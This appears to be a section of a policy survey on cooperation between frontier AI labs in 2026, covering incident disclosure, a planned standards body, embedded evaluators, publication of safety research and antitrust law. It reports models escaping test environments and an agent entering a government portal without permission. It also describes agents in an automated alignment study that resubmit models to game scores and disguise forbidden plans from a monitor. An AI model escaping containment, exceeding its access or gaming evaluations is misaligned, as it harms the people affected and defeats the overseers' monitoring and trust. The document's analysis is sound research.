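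More disclosures came in September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped test environments, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's summary of the month. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

The labs didn't always volunteer this information. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Australia's prime minister, not OpenAI, told the public in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June. Once an incident is public, a lab gains little by staying silent, so its later account is weak evidence of trust. Lehane has called for a law requiring prompt written notice to organizations whose protected systems an AI model enters without permission, and said OpenAI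 was developing its own framework for reporting serious incidents. Either would make disclosure depend less on whether the victim speaks first.

Public accounts also go to everyone, including labs that share nothing in return, so they are useful for safety but weak evidence of good relations between labs. Stronger evidence would be a lab privately warning its competitors about a near miss that nobody else had noticed. The Forum's agreement seems to allow this, but no public example exists.

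### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan a standards body

On 9 September Lehane wrote that OpenAI wanted to work with other labs on voluntary standards. Six days later he announced that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google. Neither of those labs immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal.

OpenAI traced the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In July he proposed an American organization, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

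By late September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarized its intended work:

- supporting independent organizations that test models before release
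- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- deciding what labs' voluntary safety promises should mean in practice
- setting qualifications for outside auditors

The working group disagreed about whether the body should also test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing center had too few resources to do the job properly.

The comparison with FINRA is a bit generous to the new body. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The labs had wanted federal oversight too, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has announced what the new body could do to a member that broke its rules. Each lab would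 know that a rival could leave as soon as a standard threatened an important release.

The planned body could still help by defining terms. If two labs promise to report "serious incidents", neither can tell whether the other has kept its promise until they agree on what counts as one. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the body had launched.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier labs give outside evaluators permanent access to check their safety measures. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

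Anthropic acted on the promise the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. The team consists of six people with company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less:

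| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, for biological and chemical risks |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None announced |
| 3 | Similar to employees | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic apparently didn't offer all of this at first. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets.

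METR soon published a finding that Anthropic might not have chosen to publicize. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company with complete control over the review would probably have prevented METR from publishing this. Still, the publication doesn't prove that METR was independent, since Anthropic chose its evaluator and kept the right to redact.

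OpenAI followed in November by agreeing to give four independent evaluators access. This comes closer to reciprocity than any other arrangement in 2026, because one lab accepted more exposure and a rival promised to do the same. However, Anthropic opened its systems before OpenAI made that promise, and it gave access to METR rather than to OpenAI.

An outside evaluator may be more practical. METR has now examined events inside both companies. In principle, it could tell each company whether the other takes the precautions it claims to, without revealing how either trains its models. In the game that Askell and colleagues described, this would make each company more confident that its rival will be careful, even if the two dislike each other. The arrangement would work better if the same evaluator had similar access to every frontier lab.

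### The Paris call and the companies that didn't sign

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies agreed to a declaration on AI safety at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and warning signs, including directly between AI companies. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but neither statement requires a company to tell a competitor anything.

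In other passages, the signatories went further and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection that might include test methods and tools. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting models down, even during training, but the kill switch failure in September shows that a promise may not be enough.

Official accounts differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and describes the declaration as still open to new supporters. The Dutch government's list from the next day has nine states, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, because it omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so half of the Frontier Model Forum's members signed.

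The absences are more important. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China hadn't signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. BetaKit pointed out that nobody had explained how it would be enforced. Google's absence is a little surprising, since it was planning incident-reporting standards with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. It may have objected to some other part of the text.

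Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia sent representatives to London on 4 December, when a British foundation published ten principles for responsible AI. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, these include keeping humans in control and making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design". Principles this general don't require a lab to share anything, and attending their launch takes very little effort.

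### Old ties, shared alarm or self-interest

Labs may cooperate more because many of their safety researchers already know one another than because the companies trust each other. Legg and Victoria Krakovna commented on the 2016 problem list and later co-wrote the paper on readable reasoning. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, were reportedly among those considered as scientific advisers to the planned standards body.

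Such ties make it easier to call a rival and be believed, but they had existed for a decade by 2026, so they don't explain much of what happened that year. Researchers can also trust each other when their employers don't. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have the closest ties of any two labs, yet their negotiations over new mutual tests seem to have failed.

Alarm fits the timing better, because the planned standards body, the embedded evaluators and the Paris call all came after the attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers also publicly warned of catastrophe after leaving frontier labs in September. Fear of a shared disaster can make labs cooperate even with a competitor they distrust. But the Forum's agreement and the paper on readable reasoning came more than a year earlier. Alarm also did not bring in everyone. Meta confirmed a containment failure of its own, yet Mark Zuckerberg argued that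 labs already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

The least flattering explanation is that the leading labs are writing rules that suit them. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding what they should be. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had a similar worry about "moat digging", though he was referring to the labs' requests for antitrust exemptions.

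Common standards could hurt small companies even if nobody intended it. Suppose an audit costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, and 10% for one that earns $200 million. Lehane responds that frontier safety laws should apply only to the few well-funded labs building the most capable systems. That works for laws, but a voluntary standard can spread without them. If banks and governments bought only from companies that had passed the audit, small developers would have to pay for it too.

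Cohere signed the Paris call eight weeks after Gomez's complaint. This was consistent with the complaint, because Cohere was included among the Paris signatories, whereas Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning the standards body by themselves. Those three companies could weaken his charge by giving smaller developers votes on the body's rules and by setting requirements that would sometimes delay their own releases.

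The labs are probably motivated by both self-interest and concern about safety. But nearly everything they have done together so far would make sense even if they didn't trust each other. They exchange warnings about common enemies, admit to accidents that others have often already noticed, and show their secrets to evaluators instead of competitors. OpenAI showed real restraint when it paused in September, but no rival is known to have promised to match it. There is no clear public case of a frontier lab giving up an advantage because it trusted a competitor to do the same.

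## Who contributes, who borrows and what is withheld

A lab can publish safety papers without trusting its competitors. Outsiders can count these papers, and three companies publish most of them. It is harder to find out who uses the results, because a company can adopt a published method without telling anyone.

### Counting the papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is an early count from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or if its first author worked at one of them. It also had to be about building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The researchers usually judged this from the title and abstract.

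Of the 80 papers found, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability, together more than 60% of the total. None were about risks from AI systems interacting with one another, or about controlling a model that might be misaligned. Only one was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise badly behaved to study the problem.

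Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on model organisms. That prediction looks doubtful now, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both mentoring outside researchers on model organisms and control by 2026. The count of papers was also a bit unreliable. A coding error had excluded relevant papers from the first version, and the researcher Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), assumed the data were still fairly noisy.

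The newest comparable figures are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies up to the end of May 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | D+ |
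| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | F |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | F |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |

The top three labs published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. Their combined output rose from 22 papers in 2023 to 38 in 2025, so there is no sign here that they have stopped sharing safety research.

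The institute's grade in the table combines a company's research with its strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of its own models and its support for outside researchers. Seven reviewers judged the companies against an absolute standard, so Anthropic could get a D+ despite publishing the most.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it. Some changes since then may reflect a different person's judgment about what counts. The list includes work on dangerous capabilities and misalignment but leaves out papers on hallucinations. A minor paper counts as much as a major one. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he mostly ignored collaborations. He added that a small lab deserves more credit than a large one for the same output, but he found size too hard to measure.

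### What the low publishers use

Companies that publish little safety research do use some of what others publish. Of the nine companies, xAI comes closest to free riding, because it has no papers on the list but used tests from Anthropic and OpenAI on Grok 4. DeepSeek has no papers on the list either, but it trained R1 partly with reward models. Meta used Anthropic's and OpenAI's data for Llama 2.

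These examples involve tests, which are cheap to run, and RLHF, which improves the product. There is much less evidence that labs that publish little adopt methods with no commercial benefit. For instance, OpenAI has described how it monitors the coding agents it uses internally. Another model reads each agent's full history, including its chain of thought, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. A rival could copy this from the description, but the Future of Life Institute found no public plan for monitoring internal models at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

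It found no public plan at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, but the company described one in its answers to the institute's survey. Z.ai said it logs all internal use of its models, checks it for abnormal activity, and edits or regenerates suspicious outputs. It also agreed that models should reason in ways people can follow, and that developers should be careful about training away unwanted reasoning, a danger the cross-lab paper of 2025 had warned about. A survey answer is weak evidence of what Z.ai does, but a company can evidently adopt a practice without publishing anything about it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so they may be doing more than outsiders can see.

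Paper counts also leave out the models that safety researchers experiment on. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release open weights, and DeepSeek has also released checkpoints from partway through training. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to test Anthropic's J-lens. Alibaba presumably releases Qwen for business reasons, but it is hard to call it a free rider because its rivals' safety teams depend on its models.

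The leading labs also pay for outside research. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research in February 2026, and a Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic runs a fellowship program. The institute identified no comparable grants or mentoring at the other six companies.

### Publishing research and disclosing a product

A company can publish many safety papers and still reveal little about the model it sells. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies out of 100 on how open they are about their models. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle.

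Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported that AI companies' average transparency score was 40, down significantly from the year before. Companies were particularly secretive about their training data and their models' effects on society and the environment. The report also found that xAI disclosed nothing about Grok 3's risks or what it had done to reduce them. However, xAI published more about the safety of Grok 4.

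Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, wrote their own transparency reports for the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic didn't, so the researchers compiled one for it, as they did for xAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic had the most safety papers, but it was less willing than those seven companies to report on its own product.

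### What labs hold back

Training details are commercially valuable, but withholding them makes safety research harder to use. If a method works on Claude but fails on Gemini, researchers may need to know how the two models' training differed to understand why.

Labs also withhold unreleased models from almost everyone. Anthropic gives deeper access only to what it calls "a very limited number" of testing partners, and OpenAI gives it only to independent assessors it trusts. Restricting access hides how far ahead a lab is, but it also means that a fault a rival would have noticed may reach customers.

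Raw reasoning is also valuable to competitors, who can train their own models to imitate it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the model's full chain of thought. Because OpenAI withheld raw reasoning, Anthropic couldn't run some of its tests on OpenAI's models in the 2025 exercise.

Negative results often stay private because nobody wants to write them up. DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders is an exception. If five labs each spend three months on a method that doesn't work, they use 15 months of effort to learn what the first lab could have told the others after three.

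Delaney and colleagues added that safety research might stay unpublished because it could leak capabilities to competitors or help foreign governments. They saw little problem with publishing interpretability research, but thought it safer to withhold certain work on resisting attacks, since an attacker could use it to get around the defenses. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is withholding a defense to protect the public or to protect its sales.

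### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former research scientists, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). They described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper should come out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that some papers were never published.

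Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Gemini look bad. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing its 2017 transformer paper today. DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

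DeepMind replied that it still shared hundreds of papers every year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. It also presented the rules as a way to decide early what researchers could publish, joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides* reported. The reply doesn't contradict the scientists, because a company can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few its competitors would most like to read.

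The rules seem to have been aimed mainly at commercially valuable research. They could still apply to safety papers, since a study showing that Gemini misleads its users would be both safety research and bad publicity. Withholding findings about a flaw in a rival's model is worse in one way, because the rival's customers stay exposed to it, though DeepMind could have warned OpenAI privately.

The totals show little sign that the rules suppressed much safety research. DeepMind had 11 papers on the Future of Life Institute's list in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 7 in the first five months of 2026. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect, and they can't show whether papers were delayed. Six months is a long wait for a safety method when labs release several models a year.

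Google has also restricted what its staff can say after they leave. In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned over the company's military work drew attention to a contract clause that barred them for life from criticizing Google. Some British staff feared that the clause would stop them from warning the public about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google told staff that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who had left, and it dropped the lifetime part for new employees but didn't change existing contracts.

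### Safety research done by AI systems

AI agents can now do some of this research themselves, which could make contributing and borrowing much easier. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix faults in other models. The paper covers ten faults that already have public tests, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks.

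For each fault, four agents first survey the published research. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, and chooses a method to try.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, so that it can't change its story afterwards.
3. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model.
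4. The agent trains a small open-weights model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety tests and posts the result for the other agents.

The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. Closing 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three tests scores zero, although the ordinary average is 50%. Methods that clearly damage the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions don't count.

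For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a safety test the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods nearly always did better in conversations with Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, which the agents hadn't used during these searches.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is rather unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more interesting test would give the same people 48 hours and a graphics processor.

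In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. But this time Sonnet also used Petri to choose between solutions, so the result was not independently tested.

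### Could another lab reproduce it?

Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. The main experiments use small models that are already public, from Alibaba, Meta, Microsoft, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Claude costs about $4 an hour for each agent, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not including the cost of graphics processors. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human participants, an idea that takes a person eight hours costs $1,200.

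A university group that can buy access to Claude could therefore repeat the main experiments. A rival lab might not be allowed to, since Anthropic has cut off OpenAI's access before. The rival could instead run the released code with its own agent, but the results would depend on how good that agent was. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Opus experiment exactly, because the early version of the model isn't public. A lab with a capable agent could still try the same procedure on its own unreleased models.

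This could make free riding easier. A company with no safety papers and hardly any safety staff could use the code to reduce well-known faults in its models for a few thousand dollars. It would also have less excuse for leaving those faults in.

The agents borrow heavily from published work. Almost all their methods for sycophancy built on a technique that Google researchers published in 2023, and most of their methods for power seeking used direct preference optimization, which came from Stanford. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. The team ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but automated researchers probably won't do as well if labs stop publishing.

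Cheating by agents is another worry for anyone who borrows the results. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to cheat could manipulate the evaluations.

Honest mistakes may be harder to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could fail even if no agent sabotages it, because much of the work needs judgment that neither people nor AI systems can easily check. The results could look convincing but contain a serious error that everyone misses. Anthropic's study avoids most of this problem by sticking to faults that have tests. If a lab published a flawed method for faults without tests, it could give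 all its rivals the same false confidence.

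## Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Another reason AI labs sometimes give for not sharing safety findings with competitors is that cooperating might break competition law. This fear is reasonable if the labs want to slow down together. It is probably exaggerated for most safety research, though lawyers disagree about how much protection labs need.

### What the law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding which those are:

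- **The per se rule** applies to agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. The court presumes that these are harmful and doesn't consider the companies' reasons.
- **The rule of reason** applies to most other agreements. The court examines the details and weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to swap new jailbreaks every month, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm. If they agreed instead that neither would release a new model before June, customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the old ones. If the court treated this as a plain restriction of output, the labs would lose without getting to argue that the delay made anyone safer.

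The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and state attorneys general enforce these laws. But private companies and individuals bring most antitrust suits, and they can usually recover three times their losses. An administration that favors cooperation on safety therefore can't remove all of the labs' legal risk.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts joint research agreements that meet certain conditions. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%.

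OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together would probably exceed that limit in the market for general AI models. They could still cooperate, but would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement met the general test. The regulation's automatic exemption also generally excludes agreements that limit output or sales. All three companies sell to Europeans, so an American exemption wouldn't free them from these rules.

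### From a public paper to an agreed pause

The legal risk depends mostly on whether labs have made an agreement, and what it restricts. This ranking for American law is rough, since courts look closely at the facts:

| Form of cooperation | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper, test or code | Very low | The lab acts alone, and everyone can use the result |
| Privately exchanging jailbreaks, incident reports or test results | Low | The information is technical, but people may also mention business plans |
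| Joint research under a contract | Low | Courts would normally weigh its benefits |
| Testing a rival's unreleased model | Moderate | The tester may learn what the rival will sell and when |
| Agreeing on release dates, computing power or pace | High | It resembles a restriction of output |

A lab that publishes a paper hasn't agreed to anything with its competitors. They can use the method, ignore it or try to beat it, and the paper rarely reveals future prices or release dates.

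Private exchanges are riskier because people might also reveal commercial information. If Anthropic warns Google DeepMind about a jailbreak and mentions that fixing it will delay the next Claude by two months, DeepMind learns that it can also wait without falling behind. The two labs could end up coordinating their releases without ever discussing an agreement.

An agreement about pace is legally risky even if every lab sincerely wants to prevent a disaster. The labs would argue that competition makes them cut corners, which is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing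 that competition itself is harmful. Labs might therefore lose even under the rule of reason, though their economic argument may be sound.

The wording of an agreement matters too. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own schedule.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the lawyer Nicholas Felstead examines a scheme in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs pause similar work. He considers four versions:

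- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
- The labs sign a contract to pause. This carries considerable risk, and a court might apply the per se rule.
- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if the auditor finds a danger in anyone's model. This is still risky, but an independent auditor with objective tests would give the labs some argument for the rule of reason.
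- A law requires the labs to pause. Obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

An embedded evaluator, such as METR at Anthropic, avoids most of the antitrust problem as long as no lab promises to stop when the evaluator finds a fault in a competitor's model.

The pledge in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with certain rivals and assist them could also raise antitrust problems. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting another lab would presumably need that lab's consent. The two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

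### Existing protections and their limits

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the main American protection for joint research. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, so a customer who proved a loss of $100 million would get $100 million instead of $300 million.

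Felstead thinks the Act would cover labs that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. But its guarantee applies only to people making or carrying out a contract, which doesn't suit researchers who need to talk right away. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it probably wouldn't protect an agreement to pause.

A lab can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, answer that it will, or decline to say. Even a favorable letter states only the department's present intention and doesn't stop anyone else from suing. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the process often takes months, which is too slow when a weakness needs urgent attention.

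The closest precedent for sharing jailbreaks is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cybersecurity threats, such as malware signatures, without breaking antitrust law. A jailbreak is similar, but Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that the statement doesn't settle questions about pace, capabilities or release dates.

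Congress went further in 2015 and created an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. That law doesn't cover most dangers specific to AI models. In February 2026, Congress renewed it only until the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The agencies also had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. One provision treated joint research as legally safe if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. This would have been little help if all the leading labs wanted to work together.

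### Felstead's proposals

Felstead accepts that most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Most of his proposals are meant to reassure labs about what they can already do:

1. Congress could amend the research act to allow pauses in response to specific new dangers, provided that the pauses are limited in time, transparent and open to review.
2. Congress could create an exemption for sharing information about frontier AI risks, modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity law.
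3. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbor for joint safety research, or at least promise to judge it under the rule of reason.
4. The Justice Department could invite labs to ask for business-review letters.

The first proposal would allow something that may well be illegal now, so it does more than reassure labs. Felstead offers all four proposals as starting points and doesn't draft detailed rules. He gives no figures for how long a pause could last or how serious the danger would have to be, and these limits would largely determine whether labs could abuse the exception.

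### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that goes further than the cybersecurity model, with companion legislation in the House. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) presented it mainly as a way to stop foreign adversaries from distilling American models. But the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) protects two broad kinds of cooperation:

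- exchanging information or assistance to deal with certain AI security risks
- agreeing to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, after giving the Justice Department written notice

The risks include weapons development, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft by hostile states. A warning about a model that evades monitoring would probably qualify, but a study of why models flatter people would probably remain under ordinary antitrust law.

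Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. Anyone receiving information would need internal controls on its use. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their case, or if their cooperation was likely to increase the risks overall.

Despite these safeguards, the rules for pauses are fairly loose. Companies have to notify the department of a pause but don't need its approval, and the bill doesn't limit how long a pause can last. The notice stays secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not know that a pause exists. The bill's statement that it doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market applies only to sharing information, though a pause with those aims should fail the test of purpose. A pause that reduced risk slightly but harmed customers a great deal could apparently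 still qualify.

Google supports the bill, according to Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026).

Senators also tried to pass an antitrust exemption through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that they had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. It had apparently not survived negotiations, and there is no public sign that anyone has restored it. The House passed its version of the bill in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own, MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. In late November lawmakers still hoped to finish by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip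 Exports to China*. If the exemption doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei made the issue prominent in his September essay on pacing AI development. Holland & Knight quotes him as writing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. His request mainly concerned coordinating the pace of development, which carries real legal risk.

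OpenAI acted as though it needed no exemption for the safety work it was already doing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, Lehane said that companies had often helped each other with safety and gave aviation as an example. OpenAI may still consider the law unclear, since Just Security lists it among the labs that have asked the government for help with antitrust concerns.

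Current and former officials were mostly unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson complained of "moat-digging", meaning that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading labs from competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan said that existing laws already cover dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that labs can make safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal and needs no exemption.

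Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, was more accommodating. He was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. On 17 September he said none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

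Supporters of an exemption reasonably argue that legal review can delay urgent warnings. If an Anthropic researcher finds a jailbreak that also works on Gemini, and lawyers take three weeks to approve a call to Google, attackers have that long to find it too. New guidance would help, but it wouldn't stop a private lawsuit. Some precautions also work only if several labs take them. One lab can limit a dangerous model to trusted customers, but Just Security points out that this won't keep the capability from Chinese developers if they can distill a competitor's comparable model.

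Labs could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. A lab that pauses can keep selling its existing models while spending less on the next one, and it has little to fear if its closest rivals pause too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of income helps firms hold back from a catastrophe. But it would be just as attractive to firms that only wanted to avoid competing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Some smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

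Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many thought guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against competition. This helps explain why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. Kanter is probably right about exchanging technical warnings, and Amodei is probably right that some agreements about pace need the government's help.

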